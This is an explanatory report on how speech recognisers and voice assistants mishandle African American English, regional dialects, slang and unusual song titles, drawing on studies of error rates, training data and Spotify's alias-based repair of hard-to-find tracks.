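Comparisons between groups can establish a gap without showing which features of AAE cause it. Martin and Tang (2020) looked at one feature, the habitual "be" of "he be working". According to Tang's paper with Mojarad, the study found that Google's cloud recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open system from Mozilla, made more errors on habitual "be" than on other uses of "be", as in "he will be working". Both uses involve the same word, one of the most common in English, so a missing vocabulary item can't explain the difference.

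The systems also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". Martin and Tang called this a "domino effect". A language model predicts each word from its neighbours, so one wrong word makes the next more likely to be wrong. One of their examples is "be comin'", which a recogniser may write as "became". The two sound similar and "became" is a common word, but the change turns something that happens regularly into something that happened once, in the past. A person dictating a message can easily miss this kind of error because the result is grammatical.

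One likely cause is that recognisers have had few examples of African American English (AAE) to learn from. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2022 study by Martin, which found that habitual "be", "ain't" and "done" as in "it done changed" were all infrequent in several collections that developers commonly use to train or test recognisers. One of these, LibriSpeech, consists of audiobook recordings. Mojarad and Tang also cite 2025 research which found that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models, and that common quality filters remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

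### A missing sound and a missing word

Many AAE sentences contain several features at once. If errors spread from word to word, two features together might cause more errors than the sum of those each causes alone. Mojarad and Tang tested this with consonant cluster reduction, which turns "test" into "tes'", and the null copula, which turns "She is happy" into "She happy".

The researchers took 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between two pauses) from 223 CORAAL speakers. Some contained a word ending in a consonant cluster, some contained a place where mainstream English requires "is" or "are", and 2,439 contained both. Within each set, the researchers compared utterances that used the AAE form with utterances that used the mainstream one. Every speaker was African American, so the comparison separates the effect of the feature from that of the speaker's race.

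The five recognisers were free to download. Two were versions of Kaldi, a classic system with separate acoustic and language models. Another two were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which is trained mostly on recordings without transcripts and in this test wrote out letters without a separate language model. The fifth was the smallest English version of Whisper. Overall error rates on this speech ranged from 28.5% for Whisper to 56.4% for the smaller Kaldi system.

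#### Consonant cluster reduction

Reducing a cluster mainly harmed recognition of the word that contained it. In utterances without a copula, all five systems were more likely to write the word correctly when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. Mojarad and Tang report that the odds of a correct result, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 2.16 times as high for the larger Kaldi system and 1.23 times as high for Whisper. Suppose a system gets "test" right 80% of the time when the speaker pronounces the final "t", which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 2.16 gives odds of 1.85 to 1, so it would get "tes'" right about 65% of the time. With Whisper's ratio, the figure would be about 76%.

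The effect on the WER of the whole utterance was at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five systems it disappeared once the researchers stopped counting the same utterance several times. The effect is small because one word is only a fraction of the utterance. "They just told me the best idea" has seven words, so if reducing the cluster in "best" raises the chance that the recogniser misses that word by 15 percentage points, the average WER rises by 15 divided by 7, or about two points. A rise that small is hard to detect, but it still matters to a user who needed that word.

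Two measurement problems make the figure for clusters uncertain. CORAAL's transcribers wrote "test" however the speaker pronounced it, so when wav2vec 2.0 sometimes produced "tes", an accurate transcription of the sound was counted as an error. The labels showing which clusters speakers had reduced were also generated by software. They matched one human checker's labels on 64% of the words and another's on 41%, and the two checkers agreed with each other on only 60%. Random mistakes in such labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so cluster reduction may affect recognition more than the study found.

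#### The null copula

Leaving out "is" or "are" (the null copula) had a far larger effect. In utterances without a final cluster, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher when the copula was missing, depending on the system. One extra error adds 12.5 points to the WER of an eight-word utterance, so the increase is roughly what we would expect if each missing copula led to about one more mistake.

The most obvious error would be for the recogniser to insert the missing verb. If a speaker says "She happy" and the recogniser writes "She is happy", that is one insertion in two words, a WER of 50%. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was absent, so they can't say how much of the effect comes from inserted verbs and how much from misheard neighbouring words. The difference matters to users. An added "is" does little harm to a request for "that song she singing", but someone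 dictating a text message to a friend may not want their grammar corrected.

All three kinds of recogniser had this problem. Mojarad and Tang suggest the reason may be that the recognisers all rely heavily on familiar word order. They cite a 2026 experiment by Magaro and colleagues in which Whisper and two other recognisers beat human listeners on coherent sentences, but only roughly matched them when the experimenters scrambled the surrounding words. A recogniser that depends this heavily on context can often identify "tes'" from the words around it, but the context becomes misleading when a speaker omits an expected word.

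CORAAL's recordings range from 1966 to 2019. In the utterances with both features, most examples with "is" or "are" came from recent interviews in Washington, DC, while those without them came from a wider mix of places and dates. Older or poorer recordings could therefore account for part of the copula effect. The utterances also contained other, unlabelled AAE features, and speakers may well use more of these when they drop the copula.

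#### Why the two effects add

Suppose a null copula raises a recogniser's word error rate by ten points and a reduced consonant cluster, such as "tes'" for "test", raises it by two. If the effects add, the rate rises by twelve points for an utterance with both. If they compound, it rises by more than twelve, because the error on "tes'" removes context that the system needed to interpret the phrase with the missing verb.

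Mojarad and Tang found that the two effects add. For all five systems, a statistical model that allowed the effects to compound fit the data no better than one that summed them. The estimated combined effect was slightly smaller than the sum, but the estimates were imprecise. The true combined effect could be up to about eight points smaller than the sum or four points larger.

The WER result alone would be weak evidence, because the cluster effect is so small that twelve points and thirteen are hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore also checked whether the systems correctly recognised the word containing the cluster. For the larger Kaldi system, the odds of success were about 1.6 times higher with a full cluster than with a reduced one, and about 1.3 times higher with the copula present than without it. If the success rate were 80% with a full cluster and the copula present, a reduced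 cluster alone would lower it to about 72%, and a missing copula elsewhere in the utterance would lower it to about 75%. Neither feature increased the other's effect, and both together would lower the rate to about 65%.

They ran thirty tests for compounding, including separate analyses for each type of copula. One was positive, for the larger wav2vec 2.0 system with phrases such as "they walking". Thirty tests should produce one or two positives by chance, so they treat this result as a lead to follow up.

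The features may not compound because they interfere with different parts of the task. A reduced cluster changes how a word sounds, while a null copula changes the sequence of words. Two features that both alter the sequence, such as a null copula and a habitual "be", might compound, but Mojarad and Tang did not test such a pair.

How often each kind of feature occurs explains most of the apparent conflict between their result and the 2020 conclusion that sound matters more than grammar. The snippets that Koenecke and colleagues' linguist scored averaged 3.5 pronunciation features but only 0.5 grammatical ones. A null copula makes recognition much worse in the few utterances that contain one, while differences in pronunciation affect words throughout a conversation. The 206 identical phrases also could not have revealed a problem with AAE grammar, because they included only phrases that a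 white speaker had also said.

### Whether newer systems close the gap

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2019. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap had shrunk along with the errors for other accents of English, but did not test AAE. They ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, including several versions of Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of recordings. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, and one set covered accents of the British Isles. For each set, the researchers measured the difference in WER between a standard accent, American or southern British, and the accent with the most errors.

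The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese compared with mainstream American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the British and Irish set, it widened again with the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was about average.

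Some of Metzger and colleagues' choices favour a gloomy result. Picking the worst accent in each set gives the largest possible gap, and with 16 systems only a fairly strong trend can reach statistical significance. Their most dramatic figure is a 65-point rise in WER on a single accent between a version of Whisper and the next system, MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. Because the two systems came from different companies, no user of an assistant saw their own product get that much worse. Still, if progress reliably removed such gaps, the narrowing should have shown up in more than two sets.

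The paper also offers a reason for the lack of progress. Developers' technical reports on these systems describe 61 evaluations on English test sets, only 12 of which used sets designed with a variety of accents in mind. Mainstream American English was always included. A company that tests a new model this way will notice if it gets worse for mainstream speakers, but may release it without learning that it has got worse for others.

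In Mojarad and Tang's study of AAE, a bigger model or more of the same data did not obviously help with the null copula. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model had about three times as many parameters as the smaller one and a lower overall WER (42.1% against 47.9%), but the null copula raised its WER by 13.0 points, compared with 11.1 for the smaller model. The Kaldi system trained on ten times more speech was slightly more accurate overall, but its increase was also larger, at 13.6 points against 9.7. Whisper made the fewest errors of all, but its increase of 11.7 points was about 40% of its average WER, the largest share of any system. The researchers did not test whether these differences between systems were statistically reliable.

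None of this measures the assistants people now use. The Whisper model in the study is a very small member of a family that OpenAI first released in 2022, and Mojarad and Tang left out recognisers that feed sound into a large language model, an approach Alexa+ and the new Siri have moved towards. Such models could do better because they are trained on far more text and can use more context. They could also turn AAE into mainstream English more fluently, which would make their errors harder to spot. Sharad Goel, who oversaw the 2020 study, argued in the Stanford article that independent experts should audit speech products, since the companies don't have to explain how they work. An audit of the current assistants with AAE speakers would show how well they recognise AAE.

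### The Howard and Google recordings

If the gap comes from too little Black speech in the training data, the natural remedy is to collect more. Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, have done this through Project Elevate Black Voices, the partnership Heldreth announced in 2023. In June 2025, Howard released a dataset of more than 600 hours of AAE, with speakers from 32 states.

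That is almost four times the size of CORAAL, which has about 160 hours, but less than 0.1% of the speech OpenAI used to train Whisper. If developers added it to a collection that large without giving it extra weight, it would have little effect. They would more likely use it to adjust a recogniser they had already trained, or to test one. It should suit both purposes because the speakers come from many regions.

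The team recruited people in person at events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and Black culture with the audience. Lucretia Williams, who led the project, wanted people to be able to ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy". At the end of each event, the team invited attendees to sign up for three weeks of recording. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that more than 530 African Americans took part, each receiving up to $599 for answering questions on everyday subjects such as their hobbies. On average, each person recorded a little over an hour of speech. Williams said that researchers studying vulnerable communities often "get more out of it than the actual participants".

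People who know they are contributing to a collection of Black speech also have less reason to hide their dialect than people giving orders to a phone, so these recordings should contain more natural AAE than those voice products collect. But participants were paid to answer set questions, so some may have spoken more formally than they do at home.

Howard owns the dataset and controls the licences. According to Washingtonian, it kept ownership to prevent uses that would compromise participants' privacy or otherwise harm them. Google can use the recordings to improve its products, but the first version was otherwise open only to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, who had to apply with a specific project. These terms give Black institutions a say they did not have over earlier speech collections, but they also prevent Amazon and Apple from training on the recordings.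 Alexa and Siri users therefore will not benefit unless Howard widens access or those companies collect their own speech data.

In October 2026, Hill (2026), in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, described the two institutions as using the dataset to improve recognition for Black users. Howard's announcement doesn't show how much the dataset has helped, because it gives no error rates from before and after training. To measure a gain, Google could set aside some of the speakers, train on the rest, and publish the WER for those it had set aside. That would show whether recognition of AAE had improved, but not whether the gap had closed, because all the participants were African American. To measure the gap, Google would also need white speakers who had answered the same questions under the same conditions. If it used white speakers from another collection,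 it would face the same objection about provenance as the researchers did in 2020.

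## Slang and local words that recognisers replace or miss

More recordings of African American speech should help a recogniser with pronunciations that are rare in its training data. They help less with new slang, because people keep coining words after the recordings are made.

The diary study couldn't separate the effects of slang from those of accents, and hardly anyone has measured how often assistants get slang commands wrong. Measuring this would mean recording the same people giving a command with a slang word and then with an ordinary synonym, and checking both the transcript and what the assistant did. The nearest evidence comes from recorded speech, which shows what recognisers do with unusual words, and from written tests of whether language models interpret slang correctly.

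### Sound-alike words in African American English

Linguists call two words lexical neighbours if they differ by one sound, as "test" and "best" do. Dropping the last sound of "test" leaves "tes'", which has 21 neighbours, including "guess" and "ten". Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, tested whether a language model helps a recogniser avoid confusing a word with its neighbours. The "lexical effects" in the paper's subtitle are these confusions, not errors on slang.

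The study used 34 hours of CORAAL interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, and checked words that end in a consonant cluster or in "-ing". It ran wav2vec 2.0 twice, once alone and once with a separate language model that estimated how likely each word was given the previous four.

| | Recogniser alone | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked words transcribed wrongly | 12,734 | 8,283 |
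| Of these, replaced by a neighbour | 1,006 (7.9%) | 277 (3.3%) |

The language model removed about a third of all errors on these words and nearly three-quarters of the confusions with neighbours. But Mojarad and Tang had trained it on transcripts of Washington interviews, including those in the test, so its training text contained the speakers' exact sentences. No company could include a user's next command in its training text. The figures are best read as the most that well-matched text can achieve. The recordings date from 1968 and 1969, so they contain no current slang.

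New slang tends to be short, so it can be easily confused with similar-sounding words. For *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, Ishita and Mamidi (2025) collected more than 100 terms used by children born from 2010 onwards. They put the average length at 2.9 letters, compared with 7 for millennial slang. "Rizz" is one sound away from "his", "rib" and "rise", and a recogniser would favour those words if its language model was trained on text that hardly contains "rizz". Training the model on the conversations of people who say "rizz" would help the recogniser choose it.

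### Local words in Newcastle

Newcastle, in north-east England, has a distinctive accent and many words of its own, such as "nowt" (nothing) and "bairn" (child). Most are old dialect words rather than slang, but like slang, they are rare in text from elsewhere. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, tested four recognisers on part of a 72-hour collection of interviews with 160 local people. Google's and Deepgram's had word error rates of 40% to 60%. The researchers then ran the most accurate, Rev AI, on the whole collection, where its word error rate averaged 32%.

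Two phoneticians then listened to 32 of the speakers while reading Rev AI's transcripts. They recorded 1,076 errors that a feature of the dialect could explain, leaving out those due to noise or overlapping speech. Rev AI often wrote "nowt" as "now" or "no", and "owt" (anything) as "out". It also repeatedly mistranscribed "Sunderland", "Tyne" and "Geordie", the name for the dialect and its speakers.

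The paper's percentages for its five types of error add up to 106% for men and 88% for women, so a larger follow-up is a safer source for the share of each type. That follow-up, *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026), extended the coding to 83 speakers and 3,005 errors.

| Type of error | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
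| Pronunciation | 1,826 | 60.8% | "work" becomes "wake" |
| Vocabulary | 590 | 19.6% | "nowt" becomes "now" |
| Standard form in place of a local one | 294 | 9.8% | "tummy" becomes "stomach" |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8% | "gan" (go) becomes "gun" |
| Spelling and dropped plurals | 60 | 2.0% | "maths" becomes "math" |

Pronunciation caused about three times as many errors as vocabulary, but the exact ratio depends on which errors count as vocabulary. Serditova and Tang counted "gan" and "wor" (our) as grammar because they are a verb and a pronoun, but both are also unfamiliar words for a recogniser trained on few examples of them. Counting all the grammar errors as vocabulary would raise vocabulary's share of errors to 27%.

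However, a single word, "aye" (yes), accounts for about a third of the vocabulary errors. In the first sample, two men used it constantly and Rev AI got it wrong every time. "Aye" usually sounds like "I", one of the most common words in English, so it has the same problem as "Two High". Place names account for another 13%. Without "aye" and place names, vocabulary makes up only about a tenth of all errors.

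Men's transcripts had more vocabulary errors than women's, about nine each compared with five in the researchers' statistical model. The researchers attribute this to men's greater use of local words. They didn't adjust for how often each person used such words, so the difference doesn't mean that "nowt" is more likely to be transcribed correctly when a woman says it. When Serditova and colleagues searched all 160 speakers' transcripts for "yous", the local plural of "you", they found low accuracy and no clear difference by age or gender.

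The share of errors that involve local words depends partly on how often people use them. Working out how likely a recogniser is to get a local word wrong therefore requires counting the ones it gets right as well. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) provides both counts for children's stories that professional speakers read in dialects of south-east Germany. A linguist compared about 4,200 words with a Standard German version, then checked what a large version of Whisper had written.

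| Dialect word compared with Standard German | Share of words | Whisper wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 45% | 10% |
| Different pronunciation or word form | 47% | 20% |
| Different choice of word | 2% | 63% |

Whisper was about three times as likely to make an error on a different word (63%) as on a different pronunciation or word form (20%). But different words were much rarer, so they caused only about 1.3 errors per 100 words of speech (2 × 0.63), compared with about 9.4 from pronunciation and word form (47 × 0.20). The 63% is based on fewer than about a hundred words in another language, so the rate for English slang could be quite different. Vocabulary can therefore cause few of the errors in a long interview and still be the most likely reason for failure in a short command that depends on one local word.

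### Why the unfamiliar word loses

The first reason is that these words are rare in training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open text collections and estimated that African American English (AAE) makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of training documents.

Even these figures may be too high. The researchers found the documents with a classifier, a program that estimates which variety a text is written in, and three native speakers of AAE checked a sample from one collection. The speakers found features of AAE in only 23% of the documents with the highest scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The speakers also thought that about half of the texts with AAE features probably weren't by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may also have missed AAE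 in other kinds of writing.

Developers filter such collections to remove text they consider offensive or poor. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white mainstream English. Most of the filters were also more likely to keep transcripts of AAE interviews than AAE song lyrics or tweets, a difference the researchers connect with vocabulary. However, the tweets were much shorter than the interview passages, which may account for part of the difference. Slang spreads through lyrics and social media, so these filters may remove texts from which a model could learn it. Amazon, Apple and Google don't publish their training collections, so their share of AAE could be higher or lower.

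Newer recognisers can spell slang and local words by joining smaller pieces, but a familiar word may still score higher. Suppose someone says "Play a song with rizz" (charm). The recogniser can write the last word as "ri" plus "zz", or as the single piece "ribs". It gives each piece a probability based on the sound and the text so far. To use invented numbers, if "ri" gets 0.2, and "zz" gets 0.2 once "ri" is in place, "rizz" scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If "ribs" gets 0.3, it scores more than seven times as high, and the assistant may play Lorde's song "Ribs".

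When a recogniser writes "ribs" for "rizz" or "now" for "nowt", it substitutes a familiar word that sounds similar but means something different. "Stomach" for "tummy" must have another cause, since the two words sound nothing alike. One likely explanation is that the people who prepare training transcripts tidy up what they hear, for example by writing "because" for "'cause", and the network learns to do the same. Serditova and Tang couldn't check this because Rev AI keeps its training data private. They found that Rev AI wrote "favorite" for "favourite" even when set to British English, which suggests it was trained on a lot of American text.

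The design of the recogniser also affects how much it changes dialect into standard language. In the German test, Whisper, whose final stage works as a language model, nearly always produced text closer to Standard German than to the dialect. XLS-R, which writes out characters without such a stage, stayed closer to the dialect. The larger version of XLS-R had a character error rate of 26% against a transcript in dialect spelling and 33% against one in Standard German.

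Recognisers rarely replace a local word with a standard synonym. Most of the 294 standard forms in the Newcastle transcripts replaced pronouns, such as "my" for "me" in "me life". Only about 40, roughly 1% of all errors, replaced other vocabulary. Where a German dialect used a different word from the Standard German version, Whisper wrote the standard word 8% of the time. A recogniser is therefore much more likely to write "ribs" than "charm" when it hears "rizz" in a song request.

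### Right words, wrong meaning

Even if the recogniser transcribes "Play a song with rizz" correctly, with a word error rate of zero, the assistant may look for a song called "Rizz" instead of choosing something charming. A better recogniser can't fix this, because the mistake happens when the assistant interprets the request.

Many slang terms are easy to transcribe but hard to interpret. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on the discussion site Reddit, notes that slang often gives existing words new meanings, so a language model has to infer the intended meaning from context. "Fire" is an ordinary word, but a listener who asks for "some fire songs" probably wants great songs rather than songs about flames.

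Ishita and Mamidi asked four systems to translate slang into Hindi. "GOAT" (greatest of all time) was translated as the animal, and "bet", which young people use to mean "agreed", as a gamble. They attributed 89% of the errors to missed cultural meaning. The test was small, they judged the results by hand, and the systems included Gemini 1.0 and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, both long since superseded. Translation is also a stricter test than most commands, because a system can recognise a slang meaning and still lack a natural Hindi word for it.

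Among gamers, "let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery, depending on what other players have just said. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 expressions, including this one, and reported significant gaps in the systems' comprehension. They also tested 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The systems received only text, so the test can't show whether an assistant that processes sound directly could use the speaker's tone to tell praise from mockery.

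Scores on slang tests depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven language models on example sentences with 377 Australian and Indian slang phrases blanked out. On average, the models filled the gap with the exact phrase 2% of the time, and 4% when the instructions asked for regional slang. Given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The low scores are weak evidence about comprehension, because many phrases can fit a gap. For example, "Wow" would work as well as "Far out" in "Far out, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!" The multiple-choice result is more informative, but it comes from models small enough to run on a laptop.

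The assistants on sale in late 2026 use much larger models, which probably interpret established slang better. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) found that larger models in the same family were better at inferring what a buzzword means from examples of its use. But every method the researchers tried did notably worse on buzzwords that were not in the models' training data. A word that became popular last month is therefore likely to be hard to transcribe and interpret, regardless of who says it.

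Interpreting slang matters less in dictated messages, because the assistant doesn't have to act on their content. If someone says "Tell Maya that Dad has rizz", the assistant has to spell "rizz" correctly, but only Maya needs to know what it means.

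## Song titles and artist names: Spotify's study of music that voice search could not find

Song titles and artists' names often contain slang, dialect spellings and invented words, yet a voice system has to match each request to one track among millions. In 2017, Springer and Cramer studied which popular songs people could not reach through Spotify's experimental voice app, which had thousands of users. They couldn't retrain the commercial recogniser behind the app or inspect its word list, and small developers who pay for speech recognition usually can't either.

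### A hand check of 200 hits

One researcher, an American man who spoke Standard American English, asked the app for each of the 200 most-streamed tracks in the United States in the week of July 28, 2017. He always said "Play [track] by [artist]". The app handled this request correctly as long as the recogniser got both names right, so a failure meant that the recogniser had got at least one wrong.

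He had trouble finding about 7% of the tracks (roughly 14 of the 200). He reached some of these by spelling out the title or mispronouncing it. The tracks were the country's biggest hits, and he requested them in an accent that recognisers handle well, so the failure rate was probably higher for obscure songs and for many other speakers. A test with one speaker can't show how much higher, and nobody could check a catalogue of millions this way.

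### Finding hard titles in listening records

A listener who can't get a song by voice can usually still type its name. Springer and Cramer therefore looked for tracks that were popular on Spotify as a whole but that few people had found through the voice app. They gave each track a score:

findability = log (total streams / voice finds)

A voice find means that the voice app led someone to the track. Despite the name, a high findability score means that a track is hard to find by voice. The researchers took logarithms because a few tracks had very large ratios that would have distorted the average. They flagged tracks that scored more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about 5% of values exceed in a bell-shaped distribution.

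Two invented tracks show how this works.

| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Total streams | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Voice finds | 2,000 | 20 |
| Streams per voice find | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Score (logarithm to base 10) | 3 | 5 |

If the mean score were 3.2 and the standard deviation 0.8, the cut-off would be 3.2 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 4.5. The method would flag Track B but not Track A. A track with two million streams would need to be found by voice about 60 times to avoid being flagged.

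Because the cut-off depends on the mean, the method would flag some tracks even if the recogniser handled every title well. The number of flagged tracks therefore doesn't measure how common the problem is. Springer and Cramer set the cut-off low because a false alarm meant paying for only a few recordings, while listeners would still have been unable to find a missed track by voice.

A track can also score high for reasons unrelated to recognition. A song on a popular playlist, for example, collects streams from people who never searched for it. A patent application assigned to Spotify, *System and Method for Assessing and Correcting Potential Underserved Content* (Springer, Cramer and Reddy, 2021), describes a version of the measure that reduces this problem by counting only plays that began with a request for that particular track. This version also ignores tracks with too few plays to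 give a reliable ratio. In the application's text, low scores indicate a hard title, but its formula, like the paper's, gives hard titles high scores.

### Hip-hop and the other genres

Springer and Cramer applied the method to the 5,000 most-streamed tracks over 28 days in July and August 2017. They then compared the genres of all 5,000 with those of the flagged tracks that had English titles.

| Genre | Share of all 5,000 tracks | Share of flagged tracks | Ratio |
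|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 36% | 58% | 1.6 |
| Country | 9% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Pop | 32% | 18% | 0.6 |
| Rock | 12% | 2% | 0.2 |

If every genre were equally easy to find, all the ratios would be close to 1. By these figures, the method flagged hip-hop tracks about ten times as often as rock tracks, but the rock figure is based on only a handful of songs, too few for the researchers to include rock in their statistical test. The difference among the five genres they tested, including hip-hop, pop and country, was far too large to be due to chance. They connect the results for hip-hop and country with earlier research on the distinctive language of both genres.

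People who used the voice app may have liked different music. If they rarely listened to hip-hop, its tracks would rarely have been found by voice, however well the recogniser handled the titles. Springer and Cramer couldn't rule this out, but they thought recognition explained much of the difference. Their main evidence came from a later step, in which paid volunteers asked aloud for 50 flagged tracks and the app usually failed to find 40 of them.

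That is good evidence that most of the flags were correct, but it doesn't settle the comparison between genres, because the researchers didn't run the same check on unflagged tracks. If voice users seldom asked for hip-hop, a rap title that was moderately hard to find by voice would cross the cut-off while a rock title that was just as hard to find stayed below it, and checking only the flagged tracks would miss the rock title.

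If the genre gap is real, someone who mainly plays hip-hop would have run into more of these failures than a rock fan with the same voice. The study did not compare listeners by race or dialect, so it can't show whether the app also misheard some groups more often.

### Twelve kinds of difficult title

To find out what made titles hard, one researcher sorted the flagged tracks into eleven kinds. Both researchers then labelled a sample of 100 and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on every label, which led them to redefine five kinds and add a twelfth. The kinds overlap, but they fall roughly into groups by cause.

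| Main cause | Kind of title or name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser lacks the word or prefers another | Dialect and new words | "You Da Baddest", "Litty" |
| | Names | SahBabii |
| | Languages other than English | "Despacito" |
| | Vocables (meaningful sounds that aren't words) | "OOOUUU" |
| The catalogue spells it differently | Alternative spellings | "Luving U" |
| | Wordplay | Knowmadic |
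| | Missing spaces | "DONTTRUSTME" |
| | Symbols or digits in place of letters or words | 6LACK, A$AP Ferg |
| | Numbers, dates and times | "Confessions Part II" |
| Listeners can't tell how to say it | Abbreviations and acronyms | "LUV" |
| | Other symbols | "I <3 My Choppa" |
| | Censored swear words | "P**** Print" |

In "You Da Baddest", by the rapper Future, "da" is a standard African American English pronunciation of "the". The recogniser often changed such words to mainstream English, so a listener could pronounce the title correctly and still get a transcript that didn't match it. "Litty", by Meek Mill and Tory Lanez, is a newer form of "lit", which has meant "drunk" since the late nineteenth century and more recently "exciting". The recogniser probably didn't have "litty" in its vocabulary. The rapper SahBabii built his name from "Saheem Baby", so a general word list is unlikely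 to contain it.

A name like 6LACK fails for a different reason. The singer's name sounds like "black", so a recogniser that writes "black" has transcribed the sound correctly, but the catalogue spells the name with a 6. The same problem affects "Luving U" and the artist Knowmadic, whose name is transcribed as "Nomadic", the name of another artist. The punk band Cerebral Ballzy's name sounds different from "cerebral palsy", but the recogniser still wrote "cerebral palsy", presumably because "palsy" so often follows "cerebral" in ordinary text.

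Sometimes listeners don't know how to say a title or name. Tory Lanez meant "LUV" as a spelling of "love", but the capitals can lead people to say each letter. Several words would fit the asterisks in Gucci Mane's "P**** Print", and only someone who has heard the lyrics can tell which is right. Names with numbers are so confusing that the paper itself gives the pronunciation of the singer Quinn XCII as "Quinn Ninety-Three", although XCII is 92.

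### Why adding words wasn't enough

The recogniser behind the app let developers add missing words, and would work out a pronunciation for each and raise its score. Springer and Cramer concluded that this would have solved only five of the twelve kinds. They don't name the five, but their examples show where the method works and where it fails.

Adding words to a recogniser's vocabulary suits "Litty", which has one usual pronunciation and a spelling missing from that vocabulary. It suits "MSTRKRFT" much less well, because software that guesses a pronunciation from those letters is unlikely to arrive at "Master-craft". "Confessions Part II" needs no new words, since the vocabulary already includes "two" and "2", but the recogniser has difficulty matching them to the numerals in the catalogue. It transcribed both "OOOUUU" and the "Ouu" in Lil Pump's "Flex Like Ouu" as "ooh", even though the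 two artists pronounce them quite differently. Most recognisers couldn't write a name such as V▲LH▲LL because they never produced the ▲ symbol.

Raising the score of one spelling can also make another harder to get. A recogniser that scores "Knowmadic" above "Nomadic" will write "Knowmadic" for people who want Nomadic, and one that scores "Two High" above "Too High" will get the title wrong for Stevie Wonder's listeners instead of Moon Taxi's.

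Adding every title was also impractical, because the service limited how many terms a developer could add and the catalogue held millions of tracks, many of which would have needed several pronunciations. A shorter list tailored to each listener might have fitted within the limit, but it would have favoured the music that person already played and required costly extra software.

### Repairing titles with aliases

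Springer and Cramer added aliases, extra names under which the search service can find a track, and left the recogniser unchanged. The recogniser will probably transcribe a request for Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi" as "skater boy". If the catalogue lists "skater boy" as an alias, the search will still find the song.

The researchers paid people online to record requests for the difficult titles, at 50 cents for a task that usually took less than a minute. They did not rely on an editor's pronunciation because an editor might read "LUV" as three letters when users say "love". For each track they collected at least 15 recordings of the full request, "play [track] by [artist]", along with separate recordings of the title and the artist's name. They ran all of these through the recogniser the app used, since an alias only helps if it matches that recogniser's output.

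Next they simulated the search. If more than a third of the full requests led to the right track, they treated the flag as a false alarm. Otherwise they used the separate recordings to find out whether the title or the artist's name had caused the failure, and chose the most common transcription of that part as the alias. For example, if 15 recordings of "LUV" were transcribed ten times as "love", four times as "l u v" and once as "live", the alias would be "love".

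This vote helps the majority but can leave out everyone else. The four people who spelled out the letters would still not get the song. If speakers with a particular accent produced a different transcript but were only a small share of those paid to record, their version would lose every vote too. The researchers suggest recruiting speakers who resemble the product's audience. Storing several aliases for a title would also help, and Springer and colleagues allow for this in the patent application, where the invented track "2L8" has the aliases "too late" and "too-el-ate".

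#### The test with forty tracks

Springer and Cramer tested the repair on the 1,000 most popular tracks in the United States. After they removed titles that weren't in English or that contained ethnic slurs, 50 flagged tracks remained. Ten were false alarms. The researchers randomly chose 20 of the other 40 to receive aliases in the live service and left the rest unchanged as controls. They then compared how often users found the tracks by voice in the seven days before and after the change.

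Voice finds rose significantly for the tracks with aliases (p < 0.001). Most had very large increases, though six had smaller ones. The control tracks showed no significant change (p = 0.093). The controls were important because growing use of the app would have raised voice finds anyway, and because two control tracks became findable without aliases, perhaps after the outside company updated its recogniser. Since a significant change in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, the researchers also compared them directly with a statistical model and confirmed that the tracks with aliases had gained more.

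Random assignment makes this the study's most convincing result, even with only 20 tracks in each group. However, the researchers counted only how often people found the repaired tracks, not how often requests for other songs led to the wrong one. An alias such as "love" is harmless when the listener also names Tory Lanez, but someone who says only "play love" may want any of hundreds of songs. The large percentage increases also started from very low numbers, because the researchers had chosen tracks that people hardly ever found by voice.

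The patent application also describes how software could learn rules from existing aliases and apply them to new titles without paying people to say them aloud. Software that had learned that "2L8" stands for "too late" could spell out the digits in other titles by their sound. If a listener said "Not the track I wanted", the system could check a title again. A patent application sets out what an inventor wants to protect, so it isn't evidence that Spotify used these features.

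### Slurs, and artists who want to stay hidden

The researchers removed titles containing slurs because they would otherwise have been paying people to record themselves saying the slurs. They acknowledge that a real product can't avoid such titles, since artists sometimes reclaim a slur or use it as social commentary. A listener who wants one of these songs has to say its title, and voice search won't find the song if the recogniser doesn't cover the different ways of pronouncing the slur.

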